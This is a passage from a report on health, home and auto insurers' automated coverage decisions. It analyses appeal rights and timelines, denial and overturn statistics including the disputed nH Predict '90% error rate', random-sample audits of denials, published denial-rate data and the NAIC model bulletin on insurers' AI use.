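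Disclosing scores can let others copy a simple model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone who knows the inputs can reconstruct a logistic regression with 20 features from as few as 21 exact scores. But each customer's notice contains only one score, and car insurers already quote prices online to anyone who enters a driver's details, so rivals can already collect such data. The objection to disclosure is stronger for fraud screens, because a dishonest claimant could use the reasons to avoid detection next time. SB 26-189 protects the confidentiality of fraud-prevention programs that the law requires.

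The proposal on data sources would make errors harder to correct. A customer who learns only that an insurer used "consumer reporting agencies" doesn't know where to send a dispute. The FCRA already requires the insurer to give the name and address of the agency that supplied a consumer report, so insurers can clearly name at least the direct source. Crenshaw has a better case against the October draft's requirement that companies trace data through every intermediary, and against its 15-day deadline for listing all the third parties that hold data the company doesn't have.

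To dispute a decision, a patient usually needs the coverage criteria, the facts the plan relied on and the record of her own case, including any software output that the reviewer saw, but not the model's code or weights. If she sues, a court can order wider disclosure. ERISA's claims regulation entitles her to free copies of documents relevant to her claim, including material that the plan considered or generated while deciding, even if it did not rely on it. That wording should cover a forecast of her length of stay, but plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff refused requests for nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. Federal agencies rejected a similar argument in 2015, when they told health plans that they could not withhold their medical-necessity criteria for mental health care as proprietary.

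An individual file may be enough to correct a mistake about one house, though it won't reveal a racial pattern in roof surcharges. If the insurer sends the owner the aerial photograph and its date, she can reply with an invoice showing that she replaced the roof two months later.

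## Appeals and external review

Home insurance has no standard appeal process, so the homeowner with the new roof can only hope that her insurer accepts the invoice. A patient whose health plan denies coverage can appeal to the plan and then to outside reviewers. Few patients appeal, so the results of appeals are a poor guide to denials in general.

### Appeals in commercial plans

A patient in an employer's plan or an individual policy begins with an internal appeal, in which the plan reconsiders its decision. Federal rules generally give her 180 days after the denial to file it. The plan then has 30 days to answer if she hasn't had the treatment yet, 60 days if she has, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. The person deciding the appeal can't be the one who denied the request or that person's subordinate.

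If the plan still refuses, the patient usually has four months to request external review. An independent review organization, which hires doctors to judge such disputes, normally decides within 45 days, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. The plan must follow its decision. The reviewers decide medical questions, such as whether the patient needs a knee operation, but generally not other disputes over the contract, such as whether the plan limits physical therapy to 20 visits a year.

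States run most external review programs for policies that insurers sell. Hawaii's current process dates from 2012, when the state changed its law to meet the Affordable Care Act's requirements, according to the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *2025 External Review Report* (2026). An employer plan that pays its own claims usually follows a federal process, in which the plan contracts with at least three review organizations and rotates cases among them.

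### Medicare Advantage's five levels

Medicare Advantage has a longer process. The table is based on Medicare's guide *Appeals in Medicare health plans* and CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart*. The dollar minimums are for 2026.

| Level | Who decides | How the case gets there | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan | Appeal within 65 days of the denial notice | 30 days before treatment, 60 days for payment |
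| 2 | Independent Review Entity | Automatically | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Administrative law judge or attorney adjudicator | Request within 60 days, at least $200 at stake | No statutory limit |
| 4 | Medicare Appeals Council | Request within 60 days | No statutory limit |
| 5 | Federal district court | Suit within 60 days, at least $1,960 at stake | No fixed limit |

The patient or her doctor must file the first appeal, which goes to the plan. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains that if the plan upholds any part of its denial, it must send the case file to the Independent Review Entity. A plan that misses its deadline should also forward the case, according to Medicare Interactive. The entity is a contractor with its own doctors. In urgent cases, the plan and the entity each have 72 hours to decide.

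A patient about to lose coverage of a nursing stay can't wait 30 days, so Medicare has a fast track, described in *Fast appeals*. The facility must give her notice at least two days before coverage ends. If coverage ends on a Friday, she may find out on Wednesday and must appeal by noon on Thursday. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an independent reviewer that works for Medicare. The QIO decides by close of business on the day after it has the information it needs.

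If the nursing facility patient stays past Friday and loses her appeal, she may owe for every extra day. A hospital patient who appeals on time, by contrast, pays only her usual share of the costs until noon on the day after the decision. If the nursing facility patient misses the Thursday deadline, she can still ask the plan for a fast reconsideration, but the plan covers the extra days only if she wins.

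### People refused cover or charged more

People have fewer options when an insurer refuses to cover them or charges them more. A driver who finds an error in her credit report can dispute it with the credit bureau, which generally has 30 days to investigate. The model act on credit information from NCOIL, an organization of state legislators, requires the insurer to recalculate her premium within 30 days of learning of the correction and refund up to a year's overpayment. Many states' rating laws also let her ask the insurer to check how it applied its rating plan, and appeal to the commissioner if it refuses. That could help if the insurer used another driver's mileage by mistake, but not if it applied an unfair plan exactly as filed.

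A homeowner can complain to the state insurance department, which can make the insurer explain its decision and correct any violation of the law. The department usually won't replace an underwriter's lawful judgment with its own. Many home policies let either side in a claim dispute demand an appraisal. Each side picks an appraiser, and an umpire settles their differences. Appraisers normally decide how much damage a storm did, not whether the policy covers it. If an insurer drops a homeowner because of a roof score, she generally has no right to have an independent expert inspect the roof and overrule the decision.

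### How often patients win

The Medicare Advantage figures for 2023 and 2024 come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and the last row comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Marketplace plans are individual policies sold under the Affordable Care Act, and Medicaid is public coverage for people with low incomes.

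| | Year | Denial rate | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | Over 80% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, standard requests | 2025 | 12% | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, standard requests | 2025 | 14% | – | 47% |
| Marketplace, standard requests | 2025 | 18% | – | 43% |
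| Marketplace, in-network claims after treatment | 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |

In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials, and plans fully or partly reversed about 380,000. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, and patients appealed at least 263,000. Only about 5,900 went on to external review.

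The apparent rise in Medicare Advantage denials from 7.7% to 12% may partly reflect a change in method. For 2025, KFF covered only the largest insurers, left urgent requests out of the 12% figure, and weighted the results by enrollment instead of by number of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received one request per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received three per member and denied 4.2%. If the two had the same number of members, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by members but only about 6.4% weighted by requests.

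An overall rate also hides large differences between insurers. The health department's inspector general examined requests for skilled nursing care at 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). The organizations denied 12% of requests overall, but individual insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

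External reviewers in several states overturn about half of the denials they see. In New York, they overturned 46.7% of 51,394 cases closed between May 2019 and December 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Healthcare Dive reported that the rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. A study of four states found an overturn rate of 46% for 2019 to 2023, as summarized in Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. But about two-thirds of that study's cases came from New York, so the two studies overlap heavily.

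Other programs have very different results. Reviewers for California's injured workers overturned only 10.2% of treatment denials in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California Independent Medical Review Overturns 10.2% of Treatment Requests* (2026). In Indiana, external reviewers overturned 29 of 230 denials (13%) in 2023 and 70 of 163 (43%) in 2025, according to the State of Indiana's *Grievance and Appeal Statistics*. The increase could reflect a different mix of cases or of insurers, since 41 companies reported in 2023 and only 27 in 2025. It is unlikely that insurers became three times as error-prone in two years.

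### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose that patients appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, close to the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024. Of every 1,000 denials, patients appeal 120 and win 96. Nobody outside the plan has checked the other 880. If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *r* is the overturn rate, the share of all denials that were wrong must lie between two limits:

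lowest: a × r = 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6%

highest: a × r + (1 − a) = 9.6% + 88% = 97.6%

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overturn rate can overstate the share of all denials that are wrong. If patients appealed at random, an 80% overturn rate would mean that about 80% of all denials were wrong. Suppose instead that 300 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and that patients appeal 96 of those and 24 of the 700 correct ones. The overturn rate is then 96 out of 120, or 80%, although only 30% of all denials are wrong.

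The success rate of appeals appears to depend on which denials are appealed. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients or suppliers appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of the appeals. Ambulance companies may appeal routinely, while equipment suppliers may appeal only when they expect to win.

Both limits assume that the outcome of an appeal shows whether the original denial was correct. But a plan may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing scan, and the denial could have been right on the evidence available at the time. If that explained a third of the reversals, the lower limit would fall from 9.6% to 6.4%. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold a denial, which would raise the upper limit.

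The range can be even wider for a single plan. Triple-S reported 419 denials, 18 appeals and 15 reversals for one Medicare contract in 2025. The overturn rate was 83%, but between 3.6% and 99.3% of all the denials could have been wrong. Narrowing the range requires an audit of the unappealed denials.

### The "90% error rate"

The most widely repeated figure about AI in claims decisions is the "90% error rate" alleged in the suit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts nursing stays. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs describe this error rate as known and base it on their belief that patients win over 90% of appeals, either within the plan or before an administrative law judge. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

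If the plaintiffs are right that 0.2% of denials are appealed and 90% of those appeals succeed, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

The 0.2% appeal rate and the alleged 90% also shouldn't be combined, because they describe different kinds of insurance. The 0.2% comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, and insurers in that market upheld 59% of appealed denials. Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often, and combining their 11.5% appeal rate with the alleged 90% gives a range from about 10% to 99%.

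Press coverage made the claim look stronger. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported that administrative law judges reverse about 90% of the denials that reach them and that, according to the complaint, this was evidence of the error rate. But judges hear cases only at the third level of appeal, so their cases are an even smaller and more selective group.

A wrong denial also differs from a wrong forecast. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 forecasts, the insurer denies further care in 100 of those cases, and 90 of the denials are wrong. The error rate among denials is 90%, but the wrong denials involve only 9% of the forecasts. To measure the tool's errors, an investigator would also have to check the 900 forecasts that did not lead to a denial.

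UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and suggests that the reversal figure describes the whole Medicare Advantage market. The company's objection to the figure is sound, but it doesn't show that nH Predict is accurate or that UnitedHealth's coverage denials were right.

### Why so few people appeal

The 0.3% appeal rate for marketplace claims suggests that more patients give up than actually do. Only 5% of the reasons insurers recorded for in-network denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as duplicate bills or missing information. A doctor's office can often correct such a claim and send a new one, but KFF points out that the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new claim.

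Many people don't know about their right to outside review. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with Medicare, 58% knew about outside review, compared with 34% of people with marketplace plans. Only a tenth of insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal. Even in Medicare Advantage, nearly nine in ten denials go unappealed, so ignorance can't be the only reason people don't appeal. Illness, paperwork and the risk of a large bill probably matter too. The federal figures don't record patients' income or health, so they can't show whether poorer or sicker people appeal less.

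Patients who win an appeal can still lose much of the benefit through delay. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, the company refused in November 2023 to cover Darlene Buckner's rehabilitation after heart surgery, and she won her appeal a day later. But the hospital had already discharged her, so she needed a new referral and didn't enter a nursing facility until November 21, five days after the refusal. She was back in the hospital eight days after that. The complaint attributes her complications to the delay, though one patient's history can't prove that.

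Patients who stay in a facility during a dispute may face large bills. According to the same complaint, Gene Lokken's costs were $12,000 to $14,000 a month from July 2022, when UnitedHealth ended his coverage, until he died in July 2023 with an appeal still pending. UnitedHealth denies any liability.

### Renewed denials and late payments

Winning an appeal may not end the dispute. In the suit against Humana, Sharon Merkley alleges that the company denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time without a factual basis and after she had won an appeal. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky took this allegation as true, as courts must at that stage, and gave it as one reason for letting the plaintiffs sue before finishing the appeals process. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege a similar policy, which UnitedHealth denies having.

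An insurer that repeats a denial may be acting in good faith, because a patient's condition can change. Glennette Kell, a plaintiff against UnitedHealth, won her appeal to the QIO on September 27, 2023, a day after she received another denial letter. On October 10, the same QIO agreed with the company that she no longer needed skilled care, although according to the complaint she still couldn't walk. If the insurer issues a new denial without identifying anything that has changed since the reviewer's decision, it is probably just overriding the reviewer.

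Plaintiffs in both suits also allege that insurers give up when a patient reaches an administrative law judge, the third level of appeal, so that no case gets to the Medicare Appeals Council or a court. That judge's ruling normally settles one patient's case, but the health department can designate a council decision as a precedent, and a court could rule on the insurer's practice. An insurer avoids both risks by paying the one claim at the third level.

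UnitedHealth denies this allegation too. An insurer could also have an innocent reason to pay, since a hearing may cost more than the claim is worth. The plaintiffs' explanation would be more convincing if the hearing office's records showed that insurers gave up much more often in disputes over nursing stays than in other disputes of similar value.

### AI on both sides of an appeal

A language model can make appealing a denial much less work. It can compare the denial letter with the coverage rule, search the medical record for evidence on each requirement, and draft a letter for the patient or doctor to send. It can identify missing evidence, such as a record of physical therapy, but can't supply it. It may also invent a study or exaggerate a symptom, so a doctor has to check the draft.

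KFF mentions such tools as a promising development but has no data on their results, and no one seems to have published a controlled trial. A tool's success rate is hard to interpret without the average for the same type of insurance. If its users won 80% of their Medicare Advantage appeals, they would only match the 2024 average, but the same rate on marketplace claims would be more than twice the average. Even a rate above the average might not be due to the tool, because people with strong cases may be more likely to use it. A researcher could avoid this problem by offering the tool to a random half of patients with denials and comparing how many in each half eventually got their care covered.

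If AI tripled the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, plans would receive about 1.4 million appeals a year instead of 470,000. The overturn rate would probably fall, because more patients with weak cases would appeal, but more wrong denials could still be corrected.

Plans facing so many appeals would have a strong reason to answer them with AI. The rules for commercial plans require a new person to decide an appeal, but they don't expressly require new software. If both reviewers rely on summaries from the same language model, the second may miss the same therapy record as the first and uphold the denial. Using AI to approve appeals is safer, for example when a newly submitted record clearly meets the one condition that was missing. There seem to be no published figures on how insurers' use of AI affects appeal outcomes.

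### Remedies that don't depend on the patient

Automatic referral helps patients who lose their first appeal in Medicare Advantage. It may also make plans more careful at that first appeal, because an outside reviewer will check every denial they uphold. The inspector general has suggested this as one reason Medicare Advantage plans reverse more denials than plans in Medicaid or the marketplaces, where patients must request outside review themselves. The 2025 overturn rates fit this explanation, at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces, but the programs also cover different patients and services.

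Medicare could go further and send the original denials to external review without waiting for an appeal. At half an hour per case, reviewing all 4.1 million denials from 2024 would take over 1,100 full-time reviewers. Starting with decisions to end a nursing stay, where patients have the least time to appeal, would cost less. The reviewers would still depend on the file the plan sends them, so the plan would have to include the treating doctor's full records.

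A different remedy is to reopen similar cases after a reversal. Suppose an insurer's list of code pairs wrongly omits a diagnosis, and its software denies 10,000 claims as a result. At the marketplace appeal rate, about 30 patients will appeal. If all 30 win, the insurer can pay them and leave the other 9,970 denials in place. A regulator could instead require the insurer to find out why it lost the appeals, correct the list and pay every claim that the same mistake affected.

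This works best when the cases share a cause that a computer can search for. A ruling that one patient needed 25 days of nursing care instead of 17 doesn't show how long anyone else needed. But if reviewers kept reversing denials for patients with the same diagnosis, the insurer would have good reason to recheck the others.

A draft of Senate Bill 363 (California Legislature, 2025) would have fined a health plan if more than half of the external reviews in any one category of treatment ended in a reversal. The draft also counted cases in which the plan approved the claim after the patient had requested a review, so a plan could not have avoided the fine by paying early. Such a fine could make plans more careful, but it would not pay the claims of the 9,970 people who never appealed.

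## Auditing samples of denials and publishing denial rates

An auditor can find wrong denials even among people who never appeal, by drawing a random sample of all the claims and applications an insurer denied and having independent experts decide them again from the full files. The share the experts would have approved estimates the error rate among all denials, because the sample doesn't depend on which patients chose to appeal.

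### The inspector general's 2022 study

The best-known audit of this kind is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The office asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80% of the program's members, to list every denial they issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. From about 283,000 denials, it sampled 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. After it removed ineligible cases, such as duplicate bills, 247 prior authorization refusals and 183 payment refusals remained.

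Medical coding experts checked each case against the coverage or billing rule that the insurer had cited. In 162 cases the answer also depended on medical need, so a doctor read the records. One doctor could uphold a denial, but a panel of three had to agree that the patient needed the care. This requirement probably made the estimates of wrongful denials somewhat low.

| | Prior authorization | Payment |
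|---|---|---|
| Denied requests that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Projected number that week | 1,631 of 12,273 | 28,949 of 160,378 |
| Met the rules, and insurer reversed the denial within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

After three months, insurers had corrected only about a fifth of the wrong prior authorization denials and about a third of the wrong payment denials. They reversed every wrong prior authorization denial in the sample that someone appealed, but most of the others still stood.

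Many of the wrong prior authorization denials came from clinical criteria that the insurers added to Medicare's own. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Other insurers asked doctors for unnecessary documents, including some already in the file. Most of the wrong payment denials came from staff who overlooked something or from badly programmed claims systems. In one case, software selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and treated the provider as out-of-network. The insurer noticed the error only when the auditors requested the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

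CMS's guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague for HHS OIG to tell whether 2019 denials based on requirements beyond Medicare's coverage rules broke the law. CMS now lets insurers apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

The study did not separate automated decisions from manual ones. It identified some system errors, but the sample contained too few wrong denials to estimate how common each cause was. The 13% figure is therefore good evidence about large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019, but not an error rate for AI.

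### How many cases to sample

For a simple random sample, an auditor can calculate the number of cases she needs:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the error rate she expects, *d* is the margin of error she will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate near 13% to within three percentage points, she needs 3.84 × 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 0.0009, or about 483 cases. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. The total number of denials hardly matters, so 483 cases are enough whether an insurer has 100,000 denials or a million.

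HHS OIG's margins of error were wider, partly because it sampled proportionally fewer cases from the insurers with the most denials, to limit their paperwork. In the payment sample, 31 cases from one insurer represented about 66,600 denials. A different verdict on one of those cases would have moved the overall estimate by 1.3 percentage points.

Auditors need to sample rare kinds of care separately. If long-term acute care accounts for 2% of an insurer's denials, a sample of 483 denials will contain about ten such cases, and the margin of error for them will be around 20 percentage points. An auditor who wants a margin of three points for long-term acute care has to draw several hundred more of those cases. The same applies to denials for a small racial group or for patients with a particular disability.

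Each version of a model also needs its own sample. Suppose an insurer updates its software on July 1, and the share of denials that are wrong rises from 8% to 18%. If the insurer issues the same number of denials in each half of the year, the error rate in a sample from the whole year will be about 13%, which is not accurate for either version. To sample by version, the auditor needs a log that records which version handled each request, what it recommended and whether a person changed the result. She could also use the log to compare automated and manual decisions.

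She should also sample approvals. An insurer could eliminate wrong denials by approving everything, and an audit of denials alone would not reveal the cost. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, describes a federal audit of nursing home services that traditional Medicare had paid for. Of 150 sampled claims, 91 failed Medicare's requirements or documentation standards, and the auditors projected $19.5 million in improper payments. Sampling approvals can also show whether software accepts weak requests more readily from some groups of patients than from others.

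### Audits since 2022

CMS audits Medicare insurers every year and reviews some of their denials, but it does not calculate an error rate. According to CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, that year's 39 audits covered insurers with 87.6% of Medicare Advantage members. Auditors found that some reviewers had overlooked clinical information that supported approval, and that "a system logic error" had caused some denials. CMS did not report how many denials had either cause, and it warned readers not to draw conclusions about the industry.

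A dispute over a government contract reduced the number of audits in 2025. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* advises insurers to give reviewers complete documentation so that reviewers don't deny care based only on "abbreviated summaries of medical records." The advice doesn't mention AI, but it applies to a reviewer who reads only a language model's summary.

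In June 2026, the inspector general published two more reports on Medicare Advantage, this time on care after a hospital stay. They compare denial rates for requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers rather than re-reviewing individual cases. The first three columns of the table come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

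| | Denial rate | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The skilled nursing figures look the worst, but KFF points out that insurers may sometimes reverse a denial to avoid being overruled by an outside reviewer, which would hurt their published quality ratings.

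HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) breaks down the skilled nursing figures by who processed the request. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth states that coordinators stopped using it in prior authorization in May 2023. naviHealth may also have received requests for different kinds of patients. HHS OIG did not separate automated from manual decisions, and the breakdown by processor is not a substitute for doing so.

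An insurer that audits itself can choose to examine its written criteria rather than its denials, which is easier. In November 2026 UnitedHealth released a review of how its insurance arm writes the clinical criteria for coverage decisions, and the review found few faults. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, noted that the review did not cover how the company applies those criteria to patients. Good criteria would not have prevented the 2019 payment denials in which staff missed a document in the file.

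### What insurers now publish

A 2024 federal rule required many health insurers to post prior authorization figures on their websites, with the 2025 figures due first, by March 31, 2026. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and marketplace plans sold through HealthCare.gov. It does not cover employer plans that pay their own claims.

Each insurer must publish the percentages of standard and urgent requests it approved and denied, the percentage of standard requests it approved after an appeal, and the percentage it approved after extending the deadline. It must also publish average and median response times. These figures combine all medical services except prescription drugs.

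KFF found that the typical large insurer answered standard requests in about a day. Denial rates for standard requests ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth in Medicare Advantage, and from 3% at GuideWell to 25% at Centene in the marketplaces. But KFF had trouble finding some of the reports and could not locate one for CVS's marketplace plans.

The rule does not require insurers to publish the number of requests, so a reader who sees that 0% of appeals succeeded can't tell whether patients lost every appeal or filed none. Insurers also don't have to say which services they denied, why, or whether they used AI. As KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) points out, nobody can judge from these data whether a denial was appropriate.

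Even the basic denial rate can be hard to establish. In April, KFF cited UnitedHealthcare's own 95% approval figure for Medicare Advantage. In August, KFF weighted the company's contracts by enrollment and reported that UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests. Both figures could be right if they cover different requests or weight them differently, but a reader would need the counts to check.

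Some of these gaps may close. CMS said in July that it expects insurers to include counts. A proposed rule would require those counts, but still not a breakdown by service. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they decided with technology such as AI.

CMS is also collecting more detailed data from Medicare Advantage plans. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025) invited plans to join a pilot, with the first data due in late 2026 and all plans expected to take part in 2027. For each request, a plan reports the service, the diagnosis, the reason for any denial and whether it applied its own criteria. It also reports whether an outside vendor was involved, but only as a yes or no, so CMS could not tell from that field whether the vendor was naviHealth.

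Several commenters asked for a field on AI. CMS did not add one but said it would consider more fields later. A yes-or-no answer would have limited value, since an insurer could define AI as narrowly as Cigna does for PxDx. Recording the software's version, its recommendation and the reviewer's final decision would be more useful.

### Why denial rates are hard to compare

Two equally strict insurers can publish very different overall denial rates, even if both deny 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, 12% for skilled nursing and 5% for everything else.

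| Requests | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 100 | 1,000 |
| Skilled nursing | 400 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Denials | 577 | 1,130 |
| Overall denial rate | 5.8% | 11.3% |

Insurer B's denial rate is about twice as high only because its members need more care after hospital stays. A regulator could correct for this by applying each insurer's denial rate for each service to the same mix of services, but the public figures don't include those rates.

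An insurer can also raise its denial rate by requiring less prior authorization. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, a practice known as gold carding. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 of 10,000 requests, then exempts doctors who sent half of the requests but received only 100 of the denials. It now denies 900 of 5,000 requests, so its denial rate has risen from 10% to 18%, although fewer patients face a denial.

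Resubmitted requests also distort denial rates. If two insurers each receive 1,000 requests and 100 of them lack a document, one may hold those 100 until the doctors send it, then approve all 1,000 and report no denials. The other may deny the 100 and approve them when the doctors reapply. It will report 100 denials among 1,100 requests, or 9.1%, even though it eventually approved all 1,000 patients. Counting each patient's final result would make the two insurers comparable, but it would hide the delay caused by the denials, so insurers should publish both rates.

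### What happens after a bad result

After an audit, CMS makes the insurer correct the violations and show that it has done so. It can also fine the insurer, suspend its enrollment, marketing or payments, or end its contract. After the 2024 audits, CMS imposed seven fines, from $5,800 for Geisinger Health Plan to $285,476 for Molina Healthcare. CVS estimated internally that a denial saved it about $11,000 in 2022. At that rate, the largest fine equals the savings from about 26 denials. The 2025 report lists about $1.54 million in fines, but AHA, the hospital association, says most of that was for violations involving patients' cost-sharing and payment accuracy.

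CMS has also made it easier for insurers to show that they have fixed a problem. It used to require a full validation audit, typically with new samples, for every correction. In 2025 it tried a lighter method and accepted 75% of corrections without a full audit, which cut the average time to close an audit from 219 days to 150. CMS now often confirms a change to a system's configuration in an online meeting or from documents. That is enough for a corrected letter template. But if software has been denying valid requests, these checks can confirm only that the insurer changed a setting, and CMS needs a new sample to confirm that the wrong denials have stopped.

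Repayment is more common when the error favored a provider. HHS OIG estimated that Medicare had overpaid one nursing home, Pinnacle, by at least $31.2 million, and recommended a refund. After the 2022 study, it recommended clearer guidance, better audit protocols and work on the causes of errors. CMS agreed to all three, but none required insurers to find and pay the rest of the estimated 28,949 claims wrongly denied payment in one week. A random sample can be used to estimate how many such claims exist, but it doesn't identify the ones outside the sample. Insurers could find some of those by searching for shared causes, such as the software fault that produced the wrong taxpayer number.

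The 2026 reports have had less effect so far. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommended, among other things, that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, and the inspector general still lists them as open, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

After examining insurers' prior authorization data by service in 2025, Massachusetts banned prior authorization for a range of in-network care, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. KFF reports that some of the banned requirements applied to services with many requests and high approval rates. The ban protects patients from wrong denials of those services, whether software or a person would have made the decision.

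There seems to be no published case of a federal audit leading CMS to suspend a claims tool. An insurer or regulator could set a rule in advance for when to suspend one, for example that staff must take over if the whole confidence interval for the rate of wrong denials is above 10%. HHS OIG's result of 13.3% would not have triggered that rule, because its interval began at 8.9%. With a simple random sample of 483 cases, the same result would have had an interval from about 10.3% to 16.3%, and the insurer would have had to suspend the tool.

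## Examination by insurance regulators

State regulators examining insurers' use of AI have so far mostly asked companies to describe their systems and controls. Their questions come from a bulletin the NAIC adopted in December 2023 and a set of questionnaires that 12 states tried out in 2026.

### The model bulletin

The NAIC's *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* is a template that a state insurance department can issue under its own name. It is neither a model law nor a regulation, as Hilton (2025) noted in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. It explains how existing laws on unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance and rates apply to AI. A regulator therefore can't fine an insurer just for departing from the bulletin, but has to show that the insurer broke one of those laws. Insurers may comply with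 the laws by means other than those in the bulletin.

In many states, an insurer violates the claims settlement law only if it consciously disregards the law or commits a prohibited act often enough to make it a general business practice. An adjuster who misreads one policy meets neither condition, but software that applies the same misreading to every similar claim could meet the second within days.

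Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for the responsible use of AI, and senior managers should answer to the board for it. The program should cover governance, risk management, internal controls and vendors, with stricter controls for systems that could do consumers more harm. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, but does not set a method or threshold for these tests.

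An insurer should investigate a vendor before buying its model or data. Where appropriate, the contract should include audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. During an examination, a regulator may ask for the insurer's written program, evidence that the insurer follows it, the model inventory, test results, data sources, and vendor contracts and audit reports.

Twenty-four states had adopted the bulletin by October 2025, when regulators disagreed about whether to go further and write a model law (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Connecticut departed from the template by requiring insurers based there to file a yearly AI certification. In December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing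 of AI in underwriting and claims*). Colorado and New York have their own, more detailed rules. California's insurance department was still gathering information from insurers in November and planning a public workshop (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*).

### One claims model in four exhibits

An NAIC working group proposed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in summer 2025 and renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement a year later. It consists of four questionnaires, called exhibits. Regulators don't have to use them, and they can shorten or adapt the questions. The supplement can form part of a market conduct examination, which covers how an insurer treats customers, or of a financial examination, which covers whether it can meet its obligations.

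Suppose a health insurer sells policies to employers and uses a vendor's model to forecast how long patients will stay in a nursing facility. Its nurses use the forecast to decide when to review coverage. The insurer receives version 5 of the supplement, which the NAIC presented in August 2026.

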